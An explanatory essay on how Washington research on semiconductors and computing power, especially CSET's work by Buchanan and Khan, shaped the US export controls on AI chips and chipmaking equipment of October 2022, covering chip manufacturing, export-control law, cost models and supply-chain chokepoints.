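# How national-security research on semiconductors shaped the US chip controls of October 2022

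## Chips, export controls and the two groups that studied them

On 7 October 2022 the United States cut China off from the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the equipment for making them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls at the US Commerce Department, issued the rule. It applied to all of China, including ordinary commercial buyers, and covered chips made outside the United States. *A Seismic Shift*, by analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, described the rule as the most far-reaching export control action in decades.

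From 2019 onward, researchers in Washington published detailed studies of chips as a matter of competition with China. Many of them worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Other researchers studied chips because they feared that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. This research is part of the history of the October 2022 rule, and following that history takes some knowledge of how companies make chips and how the US government restricts their sale.

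### Making an advanced chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a group of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. The circuits consist mostly of microscopic switches called transistors, and an advanced chip holds billions of them. Chips are designed, fabricated and packaged, often by different companies in different countries. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021), a CSET study, noted that a single chip often takes more than 1,000 steps and crosses borders 70 times or more before it reaches a customer.

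Designers first specify what the chip must do, then work out the logic of its circuits, and then turn that logic into a physical layout. Until the 1970s engineers drew the layout by hand. Chips now have billions of transistors, so engineers depend on specialised software, which also simulates the circuit to catch errors before manufacturing. Designing a leading AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, a primer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market for AI chips, designs its chips and pays another company to manufacture them.

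The factory, or "fab", starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across, and builds dozens of chips on it at once, layer by layer. For each layer, a deposition tool adds a thin film, which the fab coats with a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. A lithography machine then shines ultraviolet light through a photomask, a stencil-like plate that carries the circuit pattern. The light dissolves parts of the photoresist, and an etching tool carves the pattern into the material underneath. Other machines clean the wafer, polish it flat and inspect it for defects, and the cycle begins again. The lower layers form the transistors, and the upper ones form the metal wiring between them. These machines are called semiconductor manufacturing equipment, or SME.

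A fab costs billions of dollars and takes several years to build, and few companies can run one at the leading edge. According to Stanford University's *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC did 90 percent of the world's advanced chip manufacturing in 2024. American fabs made 37 percent of the world's chips in 1990 and 12 percent in 2021. Nvidia's best products are therefore American designs made in Taiwanese factories, which matters for the law.

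In the last stage, packaging, a plant cuts the wafer into separate chips, tests them and encases the working ones with connections to the outside. This used to be the simple stage. It has become harder because manufacturers now mount the processor right beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory in a single package, to meet AI chips' need for very fast data. Nvidia's H100, its most advanced chip in 2024, combines one processor with six of these stacks.

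Engineers sort chip manufacturing technology into generations called nodes. Each node is named after a number of nanometres (billionths of a metre), with smaller numbers for newer generations. The number once measured the smallest feature on the chip, which was 130 nanometres across on a 130-nanometre chip. More than a decade ago, manufacturers found it increasingly difficult to pack circuits more densely by shrinking them, so they turned to other methods, such as transistors that stand up from the surface. Density kept rising and the numbers kept falling, but a name such as "7 nanometres" now only identifies a generation and, as Stanford University explains, no longer describes any physical distance.

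### Why AI needs special chips

To train an AI model, a developer runs enormous amounts of data through it and adjusts its internal numbers a little at a time. Nearly all of the work is simple arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, and most of the calculations do not depend on one another. A central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose chip in any computer, does calculations largely in sequence, while a graphics processing unit (GPU) does many at once. Engineers developed GPUs to draw images, which requires the same kind of arithmetic, and Nvidia later adapted its larger ones to AI. Google's tensor processing units are more specialized and do little besides this arithmetic. People in the field call the computing power used to train or run an AI system "compute."

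*AI Chips*, a 2020 report from CSET, estimates that AI chips are tens to thousands of times as fast and efficient as CPUs on AI work. A thousandfold gain equals about 26 years of CPU improvement at the historical pace. AI chips do many calculations in parallel, save transistors by using less precise numbers, and speed up access to memory. Chips made at more advanced nodes also have smaller transistors, which run faster and use less energy. CSET estimated that a developer who used older AI chips would face costs and delays at least ten times greater. Older chips can still do the same calculations, however, so a government with enough money could in principle pay the extra cost.

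Developers also need these chips in bulk. IAPS collected estimates that OpenAI used about 10,000 Nvidia chips to train GPT-3, released in 2020, and about 25,000 of a newer type to train GPT-4, released in 2023. Orders of that size are hard to hide and pass through very few suppliers.

### How US export controls work

Congress created the country's first comprehensive peacetime system of export controls in 1949, at the start of the Cold War. The current system is based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which, unlike the laws before it, has no expiry date. Under the act, BIS regulates "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, while the State Department handles weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (2021), a guide for members of Congress, describes the procedure. BIS keeps a Commerce Control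 List, which gives each item a classification number, a technical description and a reason for control. An exporter looks up the item and destination and, if a licence is required, applies to BIS. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and contest the decision, ultimately before the President.

How much a licence requirement restricts exports depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications. For most of the listed chip technology that went to China, they decided case by case, and Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, found that they had mostly approved the applications. Under a presumption of denial, officials refuse unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. BIS can therefore bring a licence requirement close to an embargo by changing the review policy, without changing the list of controlled technology.

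Besides the list of controlled items, BIS has end-use and end-user controls, which depend on what an item is for or who receives it. These can cover goods that appear on no list, because nearly everything of US origin falls under BIS's regulations. The best known is the Entity List, which names foreign companies and people whom BIS has reasonable cause to believe act against US national security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to supply them, often with any item at all. Khan described the effect on Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker that BIS listed in 2018 over the alleged theft of trade secrets from the American company Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant. Staff from the American equipment company Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, engineers from other suppliers soon followed, and Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

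Fujian Jinhua was an easy target because it was a single company with a single plant, but other companies have been harder to restrict. In November 2020 the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei, which BIS had listed the year before, sold its Honor business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. BIS did not list Honor, which could then deal with American suppliers again, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. China also has a policy of "military-civil fusion", which aims to remove the barriers between its civilian industry and its armed forces. BIS argued in 2022 that this policy made it harder for exporters to tell which goods would end up in military hands. If so, controls that depend on knowing the user will miss many of those goods, and the alternative is to control the item for the whole country.

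Huawei's listing in 2019 left another gap. It stopped American companies from shipping to Huawei, but Huawei could still buy chips from TSMC because those chips never passed through the United States. BIS closed this route in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which dates from 1959 and extends US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. *Out of Control*, a critical legal comment from 2026, breaks the rule into three tests: what the foreign product is, which American inputs went into it or into the factory, and where or to whom it is going. For sixty years the first test kept the rule narrow, since the product had to be sensitive in its own right. The Huawei version dropped that test, so the rule covered nearly anything made with the relevant American technology if Huawei was the buyer. The comment's main complaint is that the United States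 now claims power over the sale of harmless consumer goods between foreigners. This is a serious objection to the Entity List versions of the rule, but a much weaker one to the version for advanced chips, which still covers only specified products.

Controls also differ in how many countries apply them. Governments adopt multilateral controls together, today mainly through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary group of 42 states that keeps a common list of dual-use goods and weapons. A unilateral control binds only those whom one government can reach. The United States can impose one quickly and without compromising with other governments, but if a company elsewhere sells an equivalent product, the Chinese buyer changes supplier and the American company loses the sale. Congress has worried about this since 1969. In October 2022, US officials conceded in briefings reported by CSIS that their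 controls would lose effect over time unless other countries joined them. The FDPR reduces this problem mainly where foreign producers depend on American technology.

### The rule of October 2022 and an imagined shipment

The rule combined nearly all of these instruments. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added high-performance AI chips, and computers that contain them, to the control list for China, and announced a presumption of denial for most licence applications. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the text of the rule, calls this a "new unilateral" control and ties it to weapons design, military planning and mass surveillance in China. New versions of the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) extended the restrictions to chips made abroad. BIS also restricted certain chipmaking equipment, along with goods bound for Chinese supercomputers or for fabs that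 make chips beyond set technical thresholds. It required "US persons" (citizens, residents and companies) to get a licence before helping such fabs, and required licences for exports that would help China build its own chipmaking equipment. It also widened the range of foreign-made goods that 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List could not buy without a licence.

In a hypothetical case, a company in Shenzhen that rents computing power to online retailers orders 1,000 top-end GPUs. An American company designed the chips, TSMC fabricated them, and they will ship from Taiwan to Shenzhen without passing through the United States. The buyer has no known military ties and is not on the Entity List.

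In October 2020 nothing in US law would have stopped the order. According to Khan, the control list did not cover GPUs, so the old FDPR, which applied only to sensitive products, did not cover them either. A separate rule covers foreign goods that contain more than a certain share of American content, but it did not cover the order either, because American design work did not count towards that share once it was inside a physical chip. After October 2022 the same order needs a licence from BIS. The chips are now on the list, and the new FDPR brings them under US jurisdiction because American equipment helped to make them. In *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls*, Rasser and Wolf (2022) pointed out that every fab uses at least some American equipment, so the rule covers every GPU of this class in the world. Officials will presume denial, and the order needs a licence even if the buyer's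 business is harmless.

Different details would bring in different rules. If the buyer had been Huawei, the Entity List and the FDPR of 2020 would have covered the order two years earlier. Ordinary processors would fall outside the new list entry, but the end-use control would still apply if they were going into a Chinese supercomputer. If the order were for an American etching machine, a purely commercial Chinese-owned fab could have bought it freely in 2020. After October 2022, the seller needs a licence if the fab makes advanced chips. The seller should expect a refusal if the fab is Chinese-owned, but gets a case-by-case review if the fab is in China and belongs to an American or allied company. An American engineer also needs a licence to repair a machine already installed in a Chinese-owned fab that makes advanced chips.

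The equipment controls of 2022 did not cover a Japanese machine with a Japanese engineer in the same fab. Rasser and Wolf thought that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands could offer substitutes for the American tools within months. The United States could therefore act alone on chips with some confidence, but it needed its allies to control tools.

### CSET and the two groups of researchers

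Georgetown University announced CSET on 28 February 2019, the same day that the centre's funder, Open Philanthropy, published *Supporting a New Technology Security Policy Think Tank* (Muehlhauser 2019). Its founding director was Jason Matheny, who had run the research agency of the US intelligence services. In Georgetown's *Q&A With Jason Matheny*, he said that CSET would spend its first two years on AI because demand for AI policy analysis had grown much faster than supply. One stream of work would compare countries' scientific and industrial strength, including their hardware. A second would examine trade policy, workforce policy and the protection of knowledge from theft. A third would study AI's effects on other strategic technologies and how rival states could avoid accidents and miscalculation.

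Unusually for a think tank, CSET hired people who could read foreign languages and handle large datasets on publications, patents and workforces, and put them together with specialists in security and law. It took offices near the Capitol. Matheny had made decisions about new technology in government with too little data, and he wanted CSET to supply what he had lacked. In the chip studies, Khan and colleagues divided the industry into its components, down to individual types of machine, and graded the United States and China on each, so that an official could see where a control might be effective.

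The national-security researchers, based mainly at CSET, studied chips primarily as a source of advantage in competition between states. The catastrophic-risk researchers studied compute primarily as a way to prevent disasters caused by advanced AI, whoever builds it. The two aims can lead to the same policy, but they differ in a case such as an American company training a dangerous system on American chips. Someone concerned with catastrophe would want control over compute to solve this problem, while an analyst of competition with China may not consider it a matter of chip policy at all.

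These definitions classify researchers by their aims rather than their employers or funders, and those aims can be mixed. In an interview, Matheny dismissed the idea that the AI of the time would lead to Skynet, the computer network in the *Terminator* films, and worried more that the systems were brittle and easy to fool. But Matheny also asked how states can cooperate on safety while they compete. CSET belongs with the national-security researchers because most of its chip work was about national security, though individuals there may have had other concerns.

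According to the usual account, national-security researchers shaped the October 2022 rule and did so largely apart from catastrophic-risk researchers. These two claims need different evidence.

The first claim is that the research influenced the rule, which without it would have come later, looked different, or not come at all. A similarity between a CSET recommendation and a clause in the rule is weak evidence of this, since officials may have reached the same idea on their own. The government had begun to tighten chip controls in 2018, before CSET existed, and by October 2020 BIS was reviewing possible controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment under the 2018 act. So the research cannot explain why Washington first turned against China's chip industry, but it might explain why the form of the controls changed. The first Trump administration mostly targeted named companies, as the Congressional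 Research Service observes, while under President Biden BIS moved towards controlling exports of whole technologies to all of China.

The second claim is that the two groups were separate, with different staff and funders, and that they reached their views about compute independently. This could be false even if the claim of influence is true. Researchers who wrote only about competition with China may have shaped the rule while sharing colleagues, a funder or a line of reasoning with people whose main fear was AI itself.

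## The AI triad and the argument for controlling computing power

The case for chip controls starts from the idea that a government can deny a rival computing power more easily than anything else AI needs. In national-security research, Ben Buchanan explained this idea most clearly. He was a CSET researcher in 2020, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and later became a special adviser on AI there.

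In August 2020 Buchanan wrote CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a primer for officials. He summarized modern AI in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. Computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and he thought doing so would help policymakers too. His example was GPT-3, a text generator that the American company OpenAI had released a few months earlier. Its engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of text. Their algorithm had around 175 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and it ran on powerful computers for days.

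The triad does not by itself show which input should most concern officials. Buchanan addressed that question in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, an article published in Foreign Affairs the same summer and reprinted in the magazine Majalla. He complained that policymakers often compared data to oil and treated compute as a dull commodity. China seems to be doing well when the competition is judged by data, because the Chinese state collects so much of it, and Chinese companies had also made progress in algorithms. But the United States and its allies are ahead if compute is what matters. Buchanan suggested that they spend more on research and consider restricting exports of certain processors or the equipment that makes them.

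The National Interest's *Is China Beating America to AI Supremacy?* ranked brainpower above computing power as an input to AI, noting that China produced 185,000 computer science graduates a year to America's 65,000. If that ranking is right, chip controls restrict the less important input.

### The steps of the argument and the evidence in 2020

Together with the work of other CSET researchers, Buchanan's argument runs as follows:

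1. What an AI system can do depends on its algorithms, its data and its compute.
2. Algorithms spread easily, and a government can seldom withhold useful data.
3. Compute comes from physical chips, and few suppliers can make the best ones.
4. Leading AI systems need ever more compute.
5. A government that wants to limit a rival's AI should therefore restrict compute.

The first step is close to a definition, but the next three are empirical claims, and the evidence for them in 2020 was uneven.

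*Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* (Flynn 2020), another CSET paper, made the fullest case against new controls on algorithms and data. Flynn compared general-purpose AI software to a machine shop, in which engineers build tools for particular jobs. American companies had already put most of this software online for free. They wanted it to spread because outside programmers improved it without pay and new employees arrived already knowing how to use it. They therefore had no reason to help the government stop copying. Controls would also have made American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers. Flynn saw a use for controls on narrow military software and sensitive military data, but thought existing rules covered both.

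This part of the argument has held up less well than the rest. Flynn assumed that a trained system could do only one narrow task. GPT-3 appeared three months later and could translate, answer trivia questions and write stories. A model like this is valuable and general, and it can be kept secret, so a government might try to control it directly. The claim that algorithms spread is true of published methods but much less true of finished models.

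The supply of chips was easier to document. Buchanan noted that companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands held more than 90 percent of the market for chipmaking equipment, and CSET was by then mapping the rest of the industry.

As evidence of the growing need for compute, Buchanan cited OpenAI's finding that the compute used in the largest AI projects had risen 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. Moore's Law, the tendency of chips to double in power about every two years, would account for only an eightfold increase over those six years. Developers got the rest by running many more chips at once and by using chips better suited to AI. Buchanan also drew on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton. Citing the history of AI, Sutton argued that researchers who build human knowledge into their programs do well at first, but then lose to those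 who use general methods and more computation.

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models," a 2020 paper by OpenAI researchers, quantified this pattern by measuring how well language models of different sizes predicted the next piece of a text. The error fell as a power law in compute, with an exponent of about 0.05, so ten times the compute reduced the error by about 11 percent. Reducing it by another 11 percent took another tenfold increase. Steady improvement therefore requires compute to grow exponentially, and a developer whose supply stays fixed soon falls behind.

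GPT-3 followed in May 2020. Training it took about 3 × 10^23 calculations, equivalent to 3,640 quadrillion per second for a whole day. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, an interview from late 2025, Buchanan called the scaling paper the strongest technical signal of the period. He then saw from GPT-3 that large investments made the machine more capable. The two together convinced him and others who were about to join the Biden administration, though he conceded that the group could not prove its view to anyone in 2021. That seems fair, since the scaling paper measured errors in predicting text rather than military usefulness, and no one could know how far the curve would continue.

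The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that the rival cannot make up for restricted compute by using larger numbers of older chips or finding better algorithms.

### What it costs to use older chips

In *AI Chips*, the CSET report of April 2020, Saif Khan and Alexander Mann modelled the cost of manufacturing chips at older nodes. They based the model on Nvidia's P100, a 2016 GPU with 15.3 billion transistors on 610 square millimetres of silicon. At TSMC's 5-nanometre node, then the newest, the same area would hold 90.7 billion transistors. Khan and Mann estimated the cost of manufacturing that many transistors at each older node.

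A wafer holds about 71 chips of this size. Older wafers are much cheaper, but their transistors take up more room, so each wafer yields fewer equivalent chips. The TechSpot article *Analysts believe that a single TSMC 5nm wafer costs $17,000* reproduced the model's prices. Dividing the wafer price by the chip price gives the number of equivalent chips per wafer.

| Node | Price per wafer | Equivalent chips per wafer | Price per chip |
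|---|---|---|---|
| 16/12 nm | $3,984 | 12 | $331 |
| 10 nm | $5,992 | 22 | $274 |
| 7 nm | $9,346 | 40 | $233 |
| 5 nm | $16,988 | 71 | $238 |

Moving from 16 to 5 nanometres cuts manufacturing costs by only 28 percent, and moving from 7 to 5 saves nothing. The Chinese technology site 雷锋网 reported in *The total cost of a TSMC 5nm chip exceeds 2,900 yuan?* (2020) that the model also adds $108 for design and $80 for packaging and testing, bringing the total cost of a 5-nanometre chip to $426.

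CSET's tenfold cost gap between older and newer AI chips therefore comes mainly from the electricity they use. Khan (2020) calculated the gap in a short companion brief, *Why AI Chips Matter*, by counting the costs of both production and operation over a typical three-year life. In *Compute Is Not a Commodity*, Buteau cites a ratio of about 33 for the newest nodes against trailing ones, from a model that includes the same kinds of cost. Buteau warns that the ratio changes with the price of electricity, the workload and how heavily the owner uses the chips.

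Khan then multiplied the tenfold gap by the advantage of AI chips over ordinary processors in training, which he put at 10 to 1,000 times, and got a combined factor of 100 to 10,000. That figure compares the best AI chip with an old general-purpose one, which no serious developer would choose. A Chinese company that lost access to the newest chips would use older AI chips, so the relevant factor is ten. Khan and Mann estimated that training a leading system cost up to $100 million, so the same work would cost up to $1 billion on chips ten times less cost-effective. Even if a government paid that once, a commercial industry could hardly pay it for every new product.

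The cost of using older chips also depends on how old they are. Khan counted everything from 16 nanometres down as state of the art, so the tenfold gap does not apply between this year's chip and last year's. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, estimated that training on Nvidia's Hopper chips costs only about 50 percent more than on their successors, the Blackwell chips. Over a longer period the differences accumulate. According to *Chip performance per dollar* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, Nvidia's recent GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100. A control that freezes a country at one generation of chips therefore costs it little at first but a great deal after several years.

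*Defying Moore*, an article in Communications of the ACM, disputes how much of this progress depends on smaller transistors. It divides a chip's work into calculation, movement of data to and from memory, and delays that neither explains. Going from 12 to 3 nanometres speeds up calculation about 14.5 times, but memory is no faster, because its speed does not depend on the node. For a typical language model, calculation takes up 64 percent of the time, memory 26 percent and delays 10 percent. If delays shrink by a factor of 2.6, a middle value in the article's range, the time required falls to

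0.26 + 0.64/14.5 + 0.10/2.6 ≈ 0.34

of what it was. The chip is 2.9 times as fast, where a simple reading of Moore's Law would predict eight. The article also models a specialised 12-nanometre chip that outperforms Nvidia's A100 and H100, which are made at 7 and 5 nanometres.

This weakens Khan and Mann's case, since a country with older tools could recover a good deal of performance through better chip design. But the new chip exists only as a model, and the 2.9 figure measures speed without accounting for electricity use. The article estimates that a 3-nanometre circuit uses less than half the power of a 12-nanometre one. American designers could also apply the same ideas at the newest node and regain their lead.

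### More efficient algorithms and slower growth

Better algorithms are the other possible substitute. *Compute & Hardware*, an online overview that draws on Epoch AI's research, reports that algorithmic efficiency doubles about every eight months. At that rate, developers can reach the same result after three years with about one twenty-third of the compute, and a system that once cost $100 million to train would cost less than $5 million.

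Compute controls cannot keep a fixed capability from a rival for long, but they may still keep the rival away from the frontier, because the leading companies read the same papers on efficiency and use the compute they save to train larger systems. The value of the controls depends on which AI systems a government fears. If a rival needs only enough performance to recognise faces or guide a drone, for example, controls delay it by a few years at most. If the advantage goes to whoever has the best system, a lead in compute remains valuable as long as more compute produces better systems.

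Later research on scaling restored some of the importance of data. The 2020 paper implied that developers should spend most of any extra compute on larger models. In 2022, Google's DeepMind published its "Chinchilla" results, which showed that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. CodeSOTA's *The Bitter Lesson* reports that the best number of parameters rises with compute to the power of 0.73 in the 2020 paper and 0.50 in Chinchilla. With a hundred times the compute, the model should be 29 times as large under the older rule, and 10 times as large with 10 times the data under the newer one. Buchanan had told policymakers to look at compute instead of data, and this finding suggests the contrast was too sharp. But it barely changes what a government can control, since much of the data is text from the open internet.

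In January 2022 CSET itself published a report, *AI and Compute*, in which Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser argued that the trend Buchanan had relied on could not last. Between 2012 and 2018 the compute used to train record-breaking models had doubled every 3.4 months. Lohn and Musser expected cost, hardware availability and engineering difficulties to end this growth, and thought that progress in the coming decade would also have to come from other sources.

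The arithmetic supports the argument that the computing power used for training could not keep doubling every 3.4 months. That rate means growth of more than elevenfold a year. At constant prices, a training run that cost $10 million at the start of 2022 would have grown into one costing about $2 trillion by the start of 2027. Cheaper chips would lower that figure, but not nearly enough to make it affordable.

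Growth in AI compute slowed but did not stop. If it had stopped, the argument for controls would have been much weaker, because China could have caught up. Epoch AI's *Estimating the costs of AI chip production* puts growth in the total capacity of the world's AI chips at about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. This figure covers all chips rather than the largest single project, so it is only roughly comparable with the earlier rate. Computing hardware also remains the largest single expense in AI development, according to Epoch AI's overview of the subject. Lohn and Musser were right that the old pace would not last, but developers still want more compute than they can get.

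### DeepSeek

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best American ones, and critics of the controls took it as proof that compute mattered less than US officials believed. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security*, a student's blog post about Buchanan's report, summarizes the argument. DeepSeek reportedly spent around $6 million on training, a fraction of what American laboratories were paying. Its engineers were short of chips and worked hard on efficiency, so the controls may have encouraged methods that made the controls less effective.

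The $6 million covered only the final training run and left out earlier experiments, salaries and the purchase of the chips. DeepSeek also trained on Nvidia's H800, which Nvidia had designed to stay within the October 2022 limits, so its result is much better evidence of what good engineers could do with slightly restricted American chips than of what they could do without them. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that, with hindsight, he would have used a different technical threshold in 2022. Part of the low price was also to be expected. If efficiency doubles every eight months, $6 million at the start of 2025 bought what $48 million had bought two years earlier.

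Defenders of the controls drew the opposite lesson from DeepSeek. Tarun Chhabra, who worked on the controls in the Biden White House and then joined Anthropic, made this case in September 2025 in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*. He argued that China has excellent engineers, electricity and capital and lacks only the hardware, and that the right question is where it would be if it had the chips as well. He cited Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who thought DeepSeek showed how important it was to maintain or strengthen the controls.

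It is the right question, but it lets defenders of the controls treat a weak Chinese model as a success and a strong one as a reason to tighten them. Anthropic also competes with Chinese developers. *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?*, an independent attempt at an answer, compares the cost of data centres in the two countries. It finds American ones much more cost-efficient, but estimates that free access to Nvidia's H200 would make the race in raw performance extremely close. This supports Chhabra on computing capacity, but does not establish how much better China's models would be.

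The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, argued that researchers need compute to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods. It therefore expected the country with more compute to make more of the efficiency breakthroughs too, and the gap between American and Chinese AI to widen if technical trends held (CNAS, 2025).

So far the US lead in compute looks much larger than its lead in models. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, estimated in Foreign Affairs that American companies control about 70 percent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 percent. He also wrote that compute, rather than models, is America's most significant advantage for now.

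A rough calculation suggests why both can be true. Suppose that algorithms double in efficiency every eight months, that both countries' compute grows 3.3-fold a year, and that new methods reach everyone at once. Each side's effective computing power then doubles about 3.2 times a year. A sevenfold lead is 2.8 doublings, so the country behind reaches any given level about ten and a half months after the leader. A very large advantage in chips therefore gives only a modest lead in time. The delay would be longer if American companies kept their best methods secret, and shorter if China concentrated its chips on a few projects.

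Companies also need chips to serve their customers, not just to train a single model, and Kahl argues that Chinese companies cannot easily match American ones in this. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that capacity for running AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had grown 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold, so companies were both adding far more chips and getting more from them.

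Chip prices and supply also suggest that greater efficiency has not made compute less important. CNAS (2026) found in May that demand for chips had more than offset the price reductions from greater efficiency. Company leaders named manufacturing capacity for AI chips as the main limit on further expansion, and an executive at Broadcom, which designs Google's AI chips, said that TSMC was reaching the limits of its production capacity.

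## Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

To restrict a rival's compute, a government has to know which sales to stop. CSET's researchers looked for items that are needed to make advanced chips and that only the United States and its allies produce, which they called chokepoints. In their map of the industry, Khan and colleagues used the term for inputs and production steps in which they rated China's capabilities as low, minimal or non-existent.

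That definition describes the industry at one moment. In an endnote, Khan and colleagues added what makes a chokepoint robust. It should be an expensive physical object that is hard to steal or copy. Making it should take unwritten know-how, and high capital costs should keep the number of suppliers small. Machines that mark wafers with a laser meet almost none of these conditions. Only American companies made them in 2019, but the market was worth about $500,000 and the technology is simple, so Khan and colleagues thought China could readily build its own.

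### Market share, dependence and networks

A country can dominate a market without holding a chokepoint. In 2019 Chinese companies had 2.9 percent of the market for tools that etch insulating materials, and American and Japanese companies had most of the rest. But the Chinese toolmaker AMEC was good enough to supply TSMC's 7- and 5-nanometre production lines, except for the finest features. The United States had taken these tools off its control list in 2016 because China could already make them. If the United States had blocked sales to China, American companies would have lost their customers there to a capable local supplier.

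Dependence on a supplier is a weaker condition than a chokepoint. *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* (Khan 2021), the policy brief that accompanied the map, reports that the United States gets 80 percent of its imported rare earths from China. Chipmakers use these metals in materials and in polishing wafers. After China briefly curbed exports in 2010, its share of world mining fell from 97 percent to 71 percent by 2018. Buyers had depended on Chinese mines only because they were convenient. Processing is closer to a chokepoint, since China still refined virtually all of the world's mined rare earths, including those from California.

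The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had meanwhile given "chokepoint" a different meaning in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). The paper describes networks in which some points, or hubs, have far more connections than others. Its main example is SWIFT, the messaging system through which banks arrange international transfers. Each bank joins because the others already have, so the hub grows and becomes very hard to avoid. The "chokepoint effect" is a state's ability to limit or penalise other countries' use of such a hub. To do this, the state needs legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that can use that authority. The United States had both in finance. On the internet, it could collect information from the hubs but had no institutions for forcing companies to cut other countries off.

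Farrell and Newman distinguish this power from ordinary dependence, in which a country needs a good and has no substitute supplier. Most of CSET's chokepoints are closer to dependence. A fab buys a lithography machine from one supplier because no other company can build it, and it would still want the machine if no other fab had one. A competitor to SWIFT has to persuade thousands of banks to move at about the same time, while a rival toolmaker has to solve an engineering problem, and a government can pay for that work and then tell its fabs to buy the result.

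The chip industry has something like a hub in the American equipment that the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) relies on. Farrell and Newman mention supply chains only briefly, but they say that some have the same centralised structure as finance.

### How CSET mapped the industry

Khan and colleagues first estimated how much value each part of the industry adds. In 2019 the three steps of production were worth $444.5 billion: $143.0 billion for design, $248.1 billion for fabrication and $53.4 billion for assembly, testing and packaging. Companies at each step buy inputs from others, so they subtracted those purchases to avoid counting them twice. Designers, for example, spent $6.8 billion on design software and $3.9 billion on core IP (ready-made circuit blocks licensed from other companies). That leaves $132.3 billion, or 29.8 percent of the total, for design itself.

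They then estimated each country's share of each segment, assigning each company to the country where it is headquartered. A country's overall figure is the average of its segment shares, weighted by the value each segment adds. The published shares give the following result.

| Segment | Weight (%) | US share (%) | US points | China share (%) | China points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | 1.5 | 96 | 1.44 | under 1 | 0.01 |
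| Core IP | 0.9 | 52 | 0.47 | 2 | 0.02 |
| Wafers | 2.5 | 0 | 0.00 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Fabrication tools | 14.9 | 44 | 6.56 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Packaging and testing tools | 2.4 | 23 | 0.55 | 9 | 0.22 |
| Design | 29.8 | 47 | 14.01 | 5 | 1.49 |
| Fabrication | 38.4 | 33 | 12.67 | 7 | 2.69 |
| Assembly, testing and packaging | 9.6 | 28 | 2.69 | 14 | 1.34 |
| Total | 100 | | 38.4 | | 6.0 |

Khan and colleagues published shares of 39 percent for the United States and 6 percent for China. The small gap in the American figure probably comes from rounding in the published shares. South Korea, Japan, Taiwan and Europe together account for another 53 percent.

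These totals show who earns money from chips, but they are a poor guide to chokepoints. If China lost its entire share of fabrication tools, its total would fall only from 6.0 to about 5.9 percent. An average also lets strength in one segment offset weakness in another, but a fab needs every machine in the sequence, and a company that cannot print circuits cannot make up for it with better packaging. The most advanced lithography machines brought in $3.1 billion in 2019, about 0.7 percent of the industry's value, yet nobody can mass-produce chips at 5 nanometres without them.

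The study's ratings of individual tools, software and materials are a better guide. They grade China's capability on a four-level scale, from high to minimal or none. China did best in packaging, where Chinese companies, mainly ASM Pacific of Hong Kong, had 35 percent of the market for machines that attach finished chips to their packages. It was very weak in design software. The whole Chinese industry employed about 300 engineers, while the American company Synopsys alone employed more than 5,000.

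Chipmaking equipment ranked as the most severe chokepoint, but China's capabilities varied even within a single segment. China rated highly in etching overall but had no machines for atomic layer etching, which removes material in extremely thin layers and shapes the smallest features of chips below 10 nanometres. That market was worth only hundreds of millions of dollars, too little for the gap to show up in a table of national totals.

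The ratings are the researchers' judgements, made without a published scoring rule, and some rely on what Chinese companies said about their own products. Sorting companies by headquarters also hides where they build their machines, and therefore which machines an ordinary American export control can stop.

### Lithography and ASML

Khan and colleagues called lithography China's top chokepoint. Lithography machines that use shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. The older advanced machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres from an argon fluoride (ArF) laser. In the immersion version, water fills the gap between the lens and the wafer for a sharper image. The newest machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light at 13.5 nanometres. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, and in 2019 it shared the market for ArF immersion machines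 with Nikon of Japan.

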